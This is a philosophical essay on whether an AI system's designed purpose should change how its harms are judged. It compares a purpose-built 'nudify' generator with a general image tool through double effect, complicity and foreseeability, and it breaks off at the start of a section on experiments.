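# Whether a system's designed purpose should change how its harms are judged

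## What it means to ask whether purpose matters

Some AI systems are built to do harm. A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually without that person's knowledge. Other systems can produce the same image, although their makers built them for illustration, advertising or play. A system's designed purpose is what its maker made it to do, and people infer it from the maker's aims, the declared use and the design. Moral philosophers, courts, military lawyers and legislators have had to decide whether this purpose should count when they judge a harm, or only the damage and whether the maker could foresee it. Their answers differ, partly because they are often answering different questions.

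### Two image generators

An example with invented numbers helps separate the questions. A company sells generator A for undressing people in photographs. A makes 10,000 images, all of them non-consensual intimate images, meaning real or faked sexual or nude images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. Generator B, a general image tool, makes 10 million images over the same period, and 10,000 of them (0.1%) are just as abusive as A's. Safeguards such as filters, refusals and abuse detection would cut B's abusive images by 90%. Real services of both kinds have produced such images.

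A is a purpose-built system, made mainly to produce a particular harmful result. B is a general system with many uses, some of which can be harmful.

A and B produce the same number of abusive images, but A's rate is a thousand times higher. Closing either would prevent 10,000 abusive images. Only the seller would lose anything if A closed, while closing B would also prevent 9,990,000 other images. Safeguards would reduce B's abusive images to 1,000 without affecting the others, provided the filters blocked nothing by mistake. A can't be fixed this way, because a filter that stopped 90% of its abusive images would stop 90% of its product.

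Anyone who feels that A is worse than B may be reacting to A's purpose, its lack of any benefit, or the lack of a fix. These nearly always occur together in real cases, so it is hard to tell whether purpose itself affects the reaction.

### Four senses of "designed purpose"

The word "purpose" can refer to what the maker wanted, what the maker declared, what the design features serve, or what users mainly do. When the seller first markets A, all four are the same. If the seller then renames A a "photo editor" and changes nothing else, the declared purpose changes, but the design features still serve the original one.

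| Sense of purpose | Where the evidence lies | A | A, renamed | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker wanted | Internal messages, business plans | Undressing | Undressing | Images of many kinds |
| What the maker declared | Advertising, terms of use | Undressing | Photo editing | Images of many kinds |
| What the features serve | Code, training data, interface | Undressing | Undressing | Images of many kinds |
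| What users mainly do | Logs, samples of output | Undressing | Undressing | 99.9% other images |

Only the declared purpose has changed. A rule based on declarations alone would permit the renamed A, and renaming a product is easy. The seller still wants the product to undress people, because that is what subscribers pay for, though it may say that it wants subscriptions and has no interest in nudity.

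The other senses can drift too. Dynamite is the usual example. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not mean it for killing people, but people have used it for that ever since. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, separates an object's originally intended function, which explains why the object came into existence, from its intended use function, which can explain why people go on making it. Objects can also have functions that nobody intended, as when a camera's face tracking follows white faces and loses Black ones. Radder (2009) goes further and gives designers no priority. On this account, a system is functional if it can really play some role that one or more people intend for it, whether they are designers, financiers or users. This account cannot by itself separate A from B. If a handful of users want B to undress people in photographs and B can do it, undressing is as much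 a function of B as illustration is. To tell the two generators apart, one has to ask about the proportions of different uses, or about why the features are there.

Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), proposes a test that can be applied to a system's features. Under this test, an artefact embodies a value when its function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Suppose A accepts one photograph of a clothed person, offers one button, and runs on a model trained on matched pairs of clothed and naked bodies. It is hard to think of another justification for that combination. B's ability to render skin has many others, including medical illustration and life drawing. Miller wrote the test for physical objects, but it doesn't seem to depend on their being physical.

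### Whether a purpose can belong to a thing

Two of the four senses, what makers want and what users do, are plainly about people. Philosophers of technology have long disputed whether a purpose can also belong to the artefact itself. According to the value-neutrality thesis, only the uses of tools are good or bad, not the tools themselves. Joseph Pitt gave the thesis its most explicit defence in 2014. In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that any values an artefact holds in a non-trivial sense must be observable in it. Since nobody can observe such values, he concludes that artefacts hold no values, or hold them only in the trivial sense that every human decision reflects somebody's values.

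Pitt's test case is a set of low overpasses on Long Island. Langdon Winner claimed in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses kept them low to stop buses, and so Black passengers, from reaching the beaches. Later writers have disputed the history. Pitt asks where the values are in the finished structures, and "do they have colors?" He finds heights and depths in the drawings, but no principled way to pick out one number as racist.

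In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) reply with the example of sea dikes. Engineers design a dike for safety against flooding, and its function is hard to describe without mentioning safety. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its use tends to bring the value about and does so because someone designed it to. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being because, although it was designed for that purpose, using it does not bring well-being about. Generator A meets both conditions, while Generator B fails the design condition, however many abusive images it makes.

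That last result is awkward, because the same reasoning would excuse a recommender system that steadily feeds its users falsehoods without being designed to. The natural repair is to say that once a bad effect keeps recurring, the designers have a duty to redesign, and "we did not intend it" is no longer an adequate answer. B's maker might point to its innocent purposes as a defense in the first week, but that defense is much weaker after 10,000 abusive images, when a 90% effective remedy is available.

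Miller's main example comes from Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. The furnaces there had more chambers than ordinary crematoria, for speed, and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. Their construction showed their purpose. Miller concludes that if such a furnace embodies an evil purpose, an engineer need not weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones before refusing to build it. The engineer would have to weigh them if the furnace were neutral, so expected misuse is a weaker reason not to build something than a bad purpose in the thing itself.

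The argument is less decisive than it looks. A as described has no benefits, so weighing benefits against harms gives the same verdict as refusing to weigh them. The two methods can differ only if A has some benefit. If 500 of its 10,000 images showed adults who had asked for them, Miller would presumably ignore that benefit, as he ignores economic growth when he judges slavery. But slavery and death camps are among the gravest wrongs, and talk of their benefits may seem indecent because of that gravity rather than because of their designed purpose.

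Heyndels thinks Pitt is wrong, but also that several of Miller's objections to Pitt fail. Heyndels argues that Pitt's mistake is to treat an artefact as a mere physical object. We can use physics to determine a car's mass and shape, but not whether it is malfunctioning, because malfunction makes sense only relative to what the car is for. Identifying a function takes some research, unlike identifying a colour, but historians, sociologists and biologists do it routinely. A function can also carry a moral value, because people can approve or disapprove of the intention behind it.

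Pitt worries that talk of values in machines lets people blame the machine. Miller answers that arms dealers use neutrality to evade blame in the same way, and Heyndels insists that responsibility stays with human beings. On all three views, the seller answers for A. The dispute matters more once the seller is gone. If the company folds and copies of A keep circulating, nobody is left to declare anything and the original aims are in the past, but the features still serve what they served before. Miller makes this point about the overpasses, which, according to Winner, kept blocking buses long after the politics behind them had changed.

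### General systems, dual use and open weights

B stands for most of the AI that people now use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries, covers general-purpose AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes this as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. Generality comes in degrees, so a tool that only retouches portraits falls somewhere between A and B.

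People often call systems like B "dual use". The term comes from export control, where it has a fairly narrow meaning. The European Union's 2021 regulation applies it to items, including software, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, compares this with looser definitions, the broadest of which covers any research object or technology that someone can put to a good purpose or a bad one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adds that the same underlying capability enables both applications. B is dual use in this broad sense because one capability has both beneficial and harmful uses, which need not be military. A hardly qualifies. Hähnel gives the example of a hand grenade, which could decorate a Christmas tree but is not made for that purpose.

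Scholars also disagree about what makes a thing dual use. Hähnel distinguishes a determinist view, based on the inherent properties of the item; an intentionalist view, based on the aims of whoever holds it; and a social contextualist view, based on the relations between the parties who exchange it. Hähnel prefers the contextualist view, with elements of the others built in, and distrusts bare lists of dangerous items because no list is ever complete and one based on risk potential alone could grow to include knives and computers. The label "dual use" also cannot settle how to judge B, since it would apply whether 0.1% or 60% of B's images were abusive.

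Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, reject the dual-use label from the other direction. They grant that AI can do good, but argue that it has a particularly violent potential, partly because its functions are too open-ended for anyone to predict them all, and partly because automation can remove humans from finding and attacking a target. Their argument has some force as a warning about military adaptation, but it proves too much as a claim about designed purpose. If open-endedness were enough to make a design violent, B would be violent by design because of the very feature that distinguishes it from A.

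An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. The 90% cut in B's abusive images depends on B's maker controlling how people run it. With open weights, users can run a copy without the maker's filters. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) highlights the 2026 safety report's finding that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace.

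### What is up for judgement, and four answers

"Is A worse than B?" can be a question about harm, blame or permission. Harm is what happens to the people in the pictures, and it is stipulated to be equal for each image, whichever system made it. It may be a further insult to victims to learn that a company built a product for this purpose, but that depends on their finding out which generator made the picture. Blame concerns how much moral criticism the maker deserves. Permission concerns whether anyone may make or supply the system, and on what conditions.

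An action can be right even when the motive for it is poor. If B's maker installs the safeguards only to embarrass a competitor, installing them is still the right thing to do. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has built much of his work on intention around distinctions of this kind. Karol Wołk describes Scanlon's account as having three dimensions: permissibility, or what one can justify to others; meaning, or what an action expresses about moral concern; and blame. The insult of a product built for abuse belongs under meaning, and one can take it seriously without supposing that the picture itself does more damage.

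Most of the arguments about designed purpose come down to one of four positions.

- **The intrinsic view.** A bad purpose makes the act of making or supplying a system worse in itself, even when the consequences are the same. It draws on the principle of double effect, on which one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that one could not cause as a means.
- **The blame view.** Purpose affects how much we should blame the maker, and has no bearing on whether the act is permissible.
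- **The evidence view.** Purpose matters only as a sign of the harm and benefit to come. Before launch nobody has the figure of 10,000, and A's purpose tells a regulator almost everything about what A will do, while B's tells the regulator very little about the 0.1%.
- **The foreseeability view.** Once we have counted what a maker could foresee and prevent, purpose adds nothing.

In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) defends the central claim of the intrinsic view, that intentions can affect whether an act is permissible. Critics such as James Rachels and Judith Jarvis Thomson had objected that this makes permissibility depend on the character of particular agents. It would absurdly imply that two companies could sell identical software to identical customers and only one would be acting impermissibly. FitzPatrick replies that the critics have misunderstood the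 role of intention in the principle, and he restates it using a distinction between types of act and particular acts.

The foreseeability view resembles the view in the ethics of consequences that permissibility depends only on foreseen or foreseeable consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that, if this were true, the line between intended and merely foreseen harm would lose the importance that double effect gives it. Some writing on research ethics takes a similar approach. Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that the idea of dual use shifts attention from what researchers intended to how they anticipate and manage risk, and to who is in a position to act. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* ties safeguards to what research could enable, whatever the researchers intend. Its example is a game character that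 teaches players to spot deception, using a mechanism that could manipulate people outside the game. Neither work shows that purpose is irrelevant to blame, but on this approach B's maker would be judged more harshly than its good intentions suggest, because 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive images were preventable.

The evidence and foreseeability views are easy to confuse, and a person can hold both. In practice, they differ over what to do while facts are missing. Someone who holds the evidence view will rely on purpose until better evidence arrives, expecting purpose to be a good guide to systems like A but a poor one to systems like B. Someone who stresses foreseeability will ask B's maker to find the missing facts.

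A and B differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to decide between the four positions. A closer comparison is between A and a tool built for clothing shops to show customers in different outfits, which turned out to attract only people who wanted to undress photographs. This tool also makes 10,000 abusive images and nothing else, and its maker knows this, regrets it and keeps selling. On the foreseeability view, the two sellers are now in the same position. On the evidence view, purpose adds no information because the images have already been counted. On the blame view, A's seller may deserve harsher criticism, but neither seller may go on selling. Only on the intrinsic view could A's seller be doing something harder to justify than the other seller, even though the two tools make the same images.

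## Double effect applied to makers and suppliers

Anyone who holds the intrinsic view needs the principle of double effect to apply to people who make and sell things. Philosophers developed the principle mainly to judge killing, and its standard examples involve bombs, drugs and runaway trolleys, so applying it to a company takes some care.

### The principle and its conditions

Philosophers usually credit the principle to Thomas Aquinas, who was writing about self-defence in the thirteenth century. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas disagreed. One act can have two effects, he argued, and a person who intends only to stay alive may use force that also kills the attacker, so long as he uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several later versions. In Joseph Mangan's, from 1949, a person who foresees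 both a good effect and a bad one may go ahead if four things are true at once:

1. The action in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots on the just side of a war. In McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), the two differ only in intention. Each bombs the same military facility and destroys the children's hospital beside it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees the children's deaths. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrender, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to destroy the hospital. Under Mangan's conditions, the tactical bomber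 may be acting permissibly, but the terror bomber can't be.

The principle does not excuse every side effect, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. A doctor cannot justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying she only wanted to stop the pain. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who foresee that they will harm others must also try to reduce the harm, even if this means taking more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit. What this duty requires can change over time. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that better pain management can remove an old justification for drugs that hasten death, because doctors now have an alternative.

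Catholic writers have traditionally treated the ban on intending an innocent person's death as absolute. A weaker, secular version requires a stronger justification for intended harm than for foreseen harm of the same size. The weaker version suits A and B better because the harm is less than death and varies in amount.

### The two makers, one condition at a time

The first condition concerns the action itself. B's maker meets it, since there is nothing wrong with offering people a tool for making pictures. A's seller, treated here as one man to keep the intentions simple, fails it because Mangan's wording refers to the action's "very object", and this man offers to undress people who have not agreed to it. He would pass only if he could choose a description such as "running a subscription website", and nearly any action looks indifferent if the description is vague enough.

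B's maker meets the intention condition, since it wants customers to make illustrations and advertisements. A's seller says he wants only money, a claim this section examines below.

Double effect also requires that the bad effect not be the means to the good one. B's maker meets this condition, because if all 10,000 abusive images disappeared, the other 9,990,000 would still exist and be just as useful. A's seller, by contrast, earns all its income from people who want the abusive images.

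B's maker has good intentions, harms nobody as a means, and meets the other conditions considered so far, but it fails the proportionality condition and so acts wrongly. Safeguards would have prevented 9,000 abusive images without losing any of the others, so the maker can't justify permitting those 9,000 by pointing to the 999 other images the product makes for every abusive one. It gains only the money it saves by leaving the safeguards out. If they would have cost $90,000, it has let people be the subjects of fake nudes to save $10 per image. That isn't a proportionately grave reason, and the same omission breaks Walzer's duty to minimise the harm.

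The duty is harder to apply because real filters make mistakes. If the safeguards also refuse 1% of innocent requests, B loses 99,900 harmless images to prevent 9,000 abusive ones, or about 11 for each. Most people would probably accept that, since someone who can't get a picture of a beach can usually try again. If the safeguards refused half of all innocent requests, B would lose 555 harmless images for each abusive one prevented, and the answer would be much less obvious. Walzer requires people to give up some benefit, but he doesn't say how much they must give up for each harm they prevent.

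Counting images may be the wrong method. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that proportionality is not a matter of adding up harms and benefits. Comparing five deaths with one may seem sufficient in a trolley problem where everyone on the tracks is a stranger, but it is not if the one person is the bystander's eight-year-old daughter. In the natural law theory that Moschella defends, it is also wrong to arbitrarily favor one group's good over another's. This principle seems relevant to B, whose customers get the illustrations while other people, many of them not customers, appear in the abusive images. It would count against B's maker even if the safeguards cost quite a lot.

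With the safeguards in place, 1,000 abusive images remain. B's maker can't call them a mere possibility, since a small chance per image becomes near certainty over ten million images. It can say that it has done what it reasonably could to prevent them, but that may not be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the customary rules of war also require warning civilians and removing them from the area where feasible. Mangan's conditions mention neither. The equivalent for B might be a quick way for people to get pictures of themselves taken down.

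### The seller who wants only the income

A's seller says he has nothing against the people in the photographs and is glad for them if they never find out. Is the harm to them a means to his end or a side effect?

Philosophers have found it hard to defend the obvious answer, which is that the harm is the seller's means because customers pay for the images and he would earn nothing without them. Jonathan Bennett argued in 1981 that even the terror bomber doesn't strictly need anybody to die, since his plan would work if the civilians only looked dead until the enemy surrendered. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, on which a person intends only what he thinks he minimally needs, under the description that makes it useful to him. A's seller needs pictures that satisfy his customers. He doesn't need anyone to feel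 shame or lose a job, so on the narrow conception he doesn't intend those things.

Defenders of double effect want to say that some harms are so close to what a person intends that they count as intended too. In Philippa Foot's example, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of cavers behind him as the water rises, and the cavers have a stick of dynamite. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. But Foot saw that it is difficult to say how close is close enough, which is known as the problem of closeness. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) find the whole notion of closeness obscure. McMahan adds that a generous account of closeness counts too many harms as intended. If killing civilians is too close to making them look dead to be a side effect, then killing an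 attacker with a flame-thrower may be too close to stopping him, and double effect would no longer justify Aquinas's own example of killing in self-defense. Moschella accepts a narrow account and its consequences. On her view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast but does not intend to die, even if he is sure that he will.

A's seller is in a weaker position than the bomber. People could look dead without being dead, but a non-consensual intimate image wrongs the person in it even before anyone shares it. The seller can still say that he intends the image and not the lack of consent. But requiring everyone in the photographs to confirm by video that they agree would, on the stipulated figures, stop all 10,000 images and end his income, so the lack of consent starts to look like something he needs. He might answer that this is just a fact about his market,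 in the way that a locksmith's income depends on burglary, but a locksmith doesn't supply the burglaries.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn tries to avoid the problem of closeness by basing double effect on a distinction between direct and indirect agency. An agent harms people directly when he deliberately involves them in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and the harm comes at least partly from that involvement. Otherwise he harms them indirectly. On this account, it doesn't matter whether the terror bomber wants deaths or only the appearance of deaths, because he wants bombs to go off around civilians, and those explosions kill them. Quinn thinks direct harm is harder to justify because the agent presumes that other people are available for his purposes. In his *Reply to Boyle's "Who is entitled to Double Effect?"* (1991), he describes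 this as subordinating victims to purposes that they rightfully reject or could not rightfully accept.

A's seller seems to be a direct agent. Customers pay for his tool because it works on photographs of real people, and those people are harmed by being put into the picture. He doesn't choose the victims or know their names, but neither does the bomber. The seller's preference that they not suffer makes no difference. B's maker is not a direct agent, because nothing in its plans depends on the people in the abusive images.

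Quinn's distinction has odd results in other cases. Fischer and colleagues imagine a man who wants to save valuable books from a bomb in a library. In one case, he asks Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box that contains it, and it kills her. In another, he carries the bomb to the far table where Mary is working, leaves it there and runs. The second act is plainly no easier to justify than the first, but Quinn's account implies that it should be, because the man makes use of Mary in the first case and merely exposes her to the explosion in the second. B's maker, without its safeguards, is rather like the man who leaves the bomb on Mary's table, and being an indirect agent is not much of an excuse.

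McMahan objects that direct agency covers too much. A court that summons a juror deliberately involves her in something and restricts her liberty, but does nothing wrong. Quinn deals with such cases by limiting the principle to acts that would violate a right anyway, which McMahan thinks leaves out too much. His own version starts from what the agent strictly intends to do to a person. The act counts as potentially harmful direct agency if that effect is bad for the person in itself, or if the agent believes either that it is bad under another description or that it is enough in the circumstances to cause significant harm or a high probability of it. Some facts cancel the objection to such an act, such as the person's consent or, for the juror, her duty to serve.

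This describes A's seller closely. He intends a photograph of a woman to become a fake nude. He knows that the fake nude is, under another description, a sexual image made without her consent, and he presumably knows that such images can do serious damage. If 500 of the people in A's images had asked for them, their consent would remove the objection in those cases but not in the other 9,500. McMahan's test is weak because it depends so much on what the seller believes. A man who deliberately avoids learning what his images do to people might pass it, though he would fail a test of what he ought to have known.

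The same tests have a surprising result for the regretful seller, who designed his product for clothing shops but attracted only people who wanted to undress people in photographs. He now knows where his income comes from, and if he keeps selling for the sake of that income, he seems to be using the people in the photographs much as A's seller does. He could dispute this, since Frances Kamm has questioned whether a person who does something only because of what it will lead to must intend that result. Even so, his innocent design protects him less than it first seemed to, because his intention when he renews the hosting contract matters at least as much as his intention when he wrote the first version.

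### Whether intention can make an act wrong

All of this assumes that intention affects whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson disagrees, and McMahan quotes her best-known argument. A pilot asks whether he may bomb a military facility when the explosion will also kill children. A believer in double effect would have to reply that it depends on what he would intend, so the pilot would have to examine his own intentions to find the answer. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes. She argues that the reasons for and against dropping the bombs are facts about the world, not about the pilot's state of mind.

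In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon explains why people mistake a fault in someone's reasoning for what makes the act wrong. Someone can use a moral principle beforehand, to decide what to do, or afterwards, to criticise how a person decided. A man who breaks a promise for money has reasoned badly, but his act is wrong because he promised. In the same way, terror bombing is wrong because it lacks the military objective that could justify deadly force, and the bomber's intention only shows what was wrong with his thinking. Scanlon also reports Thomson's example of a doctor who may permissibly give her patient a lethal dose of painkiller that he wants, but who dislikes him and enjoys giving it. The doctor has a serious moral fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a kinder doctor.

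Scanlon's account of organ transplants can be adapted to A. It is wrong to let a patient die so that his organs can save five others, because other people have no claim to the use of his body, and the benefit to them can't justify an exception to the duty to save him. Similarly, neither A's customers nor its seller has any claim to benefits that come from undressing a stranger in a photograph. B's benefits don't come from abusing anyone. This distinguishes the two generators by where their benefits come from, which the company's accounts will usually show, without reference to the makers' minds.

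Suppose A's seller gives all his income to a children's hospital. Someone who only adds up harms and benefits might have to approve, if the hospital did enough good with the money. A defender of double effect would object that the seller is doing good by means of harm. Scanlon could also object that the hospital has no claim to benefits obtained this way. So the strongest intuition behind the intrinsic view may be about how the benefit is produced, with intention as a sign of that.

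Scanlon thinks intention is sometimes relevant. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) sets out the exceptions Scanlon allows in his later book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008). One concerns people who deal with someone only because they assume he has certain aims. If a company offered to store people's holiday photographs while secretly planning to train an undressing model on them, its intention would help explain why the offer was wrong, but the underlying wrong would be that it took advantage of a false belief.

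McMahan thought in 2009 that double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers, but he defends it against both critics. He argues that it doesn't require people to inspect their own minds. The terror bomber already knows what he wants and is asking whether he may drop the bombs for that reason. McMahan says he may not, although he might be allowed to drop them for another reason. Scanlon objects that people can't choose what to see as a reason. McMahan replies with the example of a man who could easily save a stranger but cares nothing for her and has nothing to gain. If permissibility applied only to what people can choose in Scanlon's sense, this man would do nothing wrong by letting her die.

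McMahan also asks how the critics can object to terror bombing. Scanlon relies on military advantage, but that matters only because it helps to win a just war, and terror could do that too. The critics seem to need a further reason why one way of winning is acceptable and the other isn't. McMahan thinks the reason is intention. A critic could answer that the difference lies in the way of winning itself, as with the seller who funds the hospital, and it isn't clear that either side can show the other to be wrong.

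Lillehammer gives a counterexample closer to fake nudes. Someone truthfully tells a man's friends that he was thrown out of a talent contest, purely to humiliate him. This seems wrong because it is an act of humiliation, and without the intention it wouldn't be one. A person who makes a fake nude of a former partner to shame her is doing the same kind of thing. It doesn't follow that A's seller is doing it too, since he may not know that she exists.

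Other defenders try to keep intention in the principle without making the verdict depend on one agent's mind. FitzPatrick did this by appealing to types of act, and Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, appeals to possible intentions. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, rejects the charge that defenders confuse judging acts with judging agents. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, identifies a separate difficulty with Quinn's rationale. If an agent's objectionable reasons make an act wrong, then some acts that double effect is supposed to permit are also wrong, because people can do them for the same reasons.

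The blame view has its own difficulty. Bennett doubted that the distinction between means and side effects makes much difference even to a person's character. A's seller and B's maker may both ultimately want money. A's seller accepts 10,000 abusive images to get it, and B's maker, if it leaves out the safeguards, accepts 9,000 to save $10 per image. The maker's attitude is not obviously much better than the seller's.

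Even if intention affects permissibility, regulators may have little reason to act on it. McMahan thinks that people are responsible mainly for their own intentions. A commander with a justified target may send a competent pilot whose aim is to kill civilians, if the only well-meaning pilot would probably miss. McMahan would also save 101 people from accidentally falling off a cliff rather than 100 from murder. On this reasoning, a regulator that could deal with only one generator should choose the one where it can prevent more abuse. Closing A would prevent 10,000 abusive images and putting safeguards on B would prevent 9,000, so the regulator should close A. If B's abusive output doubled, the regulator should put safeguards on B instead, whatever A's seller intended.

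### When a user does the final harm

Unlike the bombers, who drop their own bombs, neither maker chooses whose photograph goes into a generator. But even if the commander doesn't answer for his pilots' intentions, makers may still answer for their users'. The commander had a good enough reason for the raid whichever pilot flew it, while A's seller has no comparable reason for any of his sales.

Complicity is contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, rather than doing wrong jointly with them. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that an accomplice must perform some contributing action and that performing one is always blameworthy. He also distinguishes enabling harm from facilitating and condoning it. In the everyday sense of these words, A's seller enables the abuse if the customer couldn't have made the image otherwise, and facilitates it if he could have, but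 with more trouble. B's maker comes closer to condoning abuse if it reads the complaints and still leaves out the safeguards. Even after the maker installs them, its tool plays a part in 1,000 abusive images, but calling the maker an accomplice to all of them seems harsh.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that to be blamed, a contributor must at least have known, or could and should have known, that he might be helping with something wrong. Beyond that, his blame can vary greatly. According to a summary of their account, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, it depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible he is, how much he contributes, and how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. His responsibility depends on whether he acts voluntarily and what he knows. His contribution is larger if it is central to the wrong or if he helped to plan it. Sharing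 the wrongdoer's purpose makes him more blameworthy, but he can be to blame without sharing it.

Each abusive image is equally bad whoever supplied the tool. A's seller knows what every sale is for, and by designing a one-button tool he has done much of the customer's planning. B's maker knows that roughly one image in a thousand is abusive, though at first it may not know which, and that is still enough to meet the minimum. A's seller may share very little of his customers' purpose if he doesn't care whether anyone is humiliated, but he is still badly complicit because he knows and contributes so much.

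Supplying something *for* a use involves more than knowing that the use will happen. Fischer and colleagues describe a man with a murderous plan as "tugged and guided by evil", meaning that he would adjust his behaviour to bring the death about. This suggests a practical test for suppliers, which is what they would do if an update accidentally stopped both generators from undressing people. A's seller would restore the feature that night. B's maker might not notice, and if it did, it would have no reason to bring the feature back. The regretful seller would have to decide whether to restore it, and if he did, he would from then on be supplying the tool for undressing people, whatever he built it for. Courts' rules on when a supplier becomes an accomplice may not match this test.

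### What a maker could foresee, and what purpose predicts

On the foreseeability view, most of this inquiry into intent is unnecessary. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) defend a version of this view for civilian AI later used in wars and other conflicts, holding developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, intended or not. A man is not to blame for breathing if, unknown to him, a machine kills a stranger whenever he takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. But someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about what will happen.

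Trusilo and Danks think that conflict uses of civilian AI are foreseeable in the same way as the injury from the rock. One of their examples is a battlefield assistant, demonstrated by the company Palantir, that ran on an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for conflict. The resulting responsibility is only prima facie, and developers can reduce or even remove it by testing what their systems would let untrained people do, putting traceable marks in their models, and monitoring for misuse. B's maker could therefore cite its safeguards in its defence, but not its good intentions.

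Trusilo and Danks acknowledge the objection that people don't blame a hammer manufacturer when someone misuses a hammer. Foreseeable misuse can't be enough to make a manufacturer blameworthy, because assaults with hammers are foreseeable. Blame must also depend on how much harm the misuse does and whether the manufacturer could prevent it without ruining the product. B's maker can prevent 90% of the abuse and keep its product. If no safeguard worked, B's maker would be much more like the hammer manufacturer, though it might then have to consider whether to offer the product at all.

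They also exclude systems that developers explicitly designed for security uses, such as autonomous weapons. So their argument shows that good intentions don't excuse a maker, but it leaves open whether bad intentions make things worse. Someone could accept the whole argument and still hold the intrinsic view.

A proper test of the foreseeability view needs a case with a bad intention and almost no foreseeable harm, such as one from McMahan. A man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, with a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him. In one version, the nephew ignores the risk as negligible. In the other, he sends his uncle out because of the risk, hoping to inherit. The foreseeable harm is the same, so both requests are permissible on the foreseeability view. McMahan thinks the intention transforms the morality of the act. If he is right, the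 same applies to a developer who releases an ordinary model hoping for a one-in-a-million disaster.

Similarly, a seller might set out to build A but, through incompetence, produce an app that only returns the original photograph. On the blame view, he and the greedy nephew are nasty people who have done nothing impermissible. Part of this disagreement may be about words. McMahan accepts that an act can be permissible relative to the facts, to the available evidence, or to what the agent believes. Selling the useless app abuses nobody relative to the facts, although it may cheat the customers, but relative to what the seller believed when he launched it, he was selling a tool for abuse.

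The evidence view is a different explanation. Lillehammer reports that Scanlon himself accepts that intentions have "predictive significance". A person who breaks a promise to hurt someone may well do more harm later. The greedy nephew will probably send his uncle out in the next storm, and the incompetent seller may hire a better programmer, so there is good reason to watch them both even if the first attempt did no harm.

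A system's purpose helps estimate the share of its uses that are abusive, but not so much the total amount of abuse, so a regulator who knows only that A is purpose-built and B is general can't tell that their totals are equal. Even after someone has counted the images, purpose may help predict next year's total, because A's seller will fix any update that gets in his way, while B's regretful seller might welcome a reason to change his product.

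On the evidence view, a maker's aims would not matter to the judgement if logs and tests were a better guide to what the maker would do next. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks the greedy nephew wrongs his uncle the first time, but a regulator deciding which systems to inspect can accept it.

### Acts, agents and tools

For A and B as described, all four positions imply that A's seller should stop and B's maker should install the safeguards. The intrinsic view makes a difference mainly in cases such as failed attempts and tiny risks taken in the hope of causing harm. Whether a bad intention makes those acts impermissible remains unsettled. The case for letting aims affect blame is stronger, even if Bennett is right that the line between means and side effects doesn't always match how bad a person is.

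Mangan's conditions, and the tests that Quinn and McMahan put in their place, apply to a person performing an action, so none of this is a rating of the generators themselves. A has no intentions, and the same copy of it can be involved in very different acts. Its seller sells it, and a customer uses it on a colleague. A researcher might run the same software on photographs of consenting volunteers, to produce examples for a program that detects fakes, and could meet all four of Mangan's conditions.

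A judgement about A based on these acts requires a further claim about people. One possible claim, which draws on Frugé's idea of possible intentions, is that hardly anyone could have a decent plan for selling A to the public. Another is that a tool with A's features will nearly always end up with people who want to abuse it. Either claim might justify a ban on selling A, and either would allow an exception for the researcher.

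## Experiments on how people judge intended and foreseen harm

Much of the argument about double effect depends on how people react to invented cases such as the two bombers. Philosophers usually report their own reactions and hope that readers share them. Psychologists have tested whether other people share these reactions, mostly by giving participants different versions of a short story and comparing their answers.

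### Means and side effects

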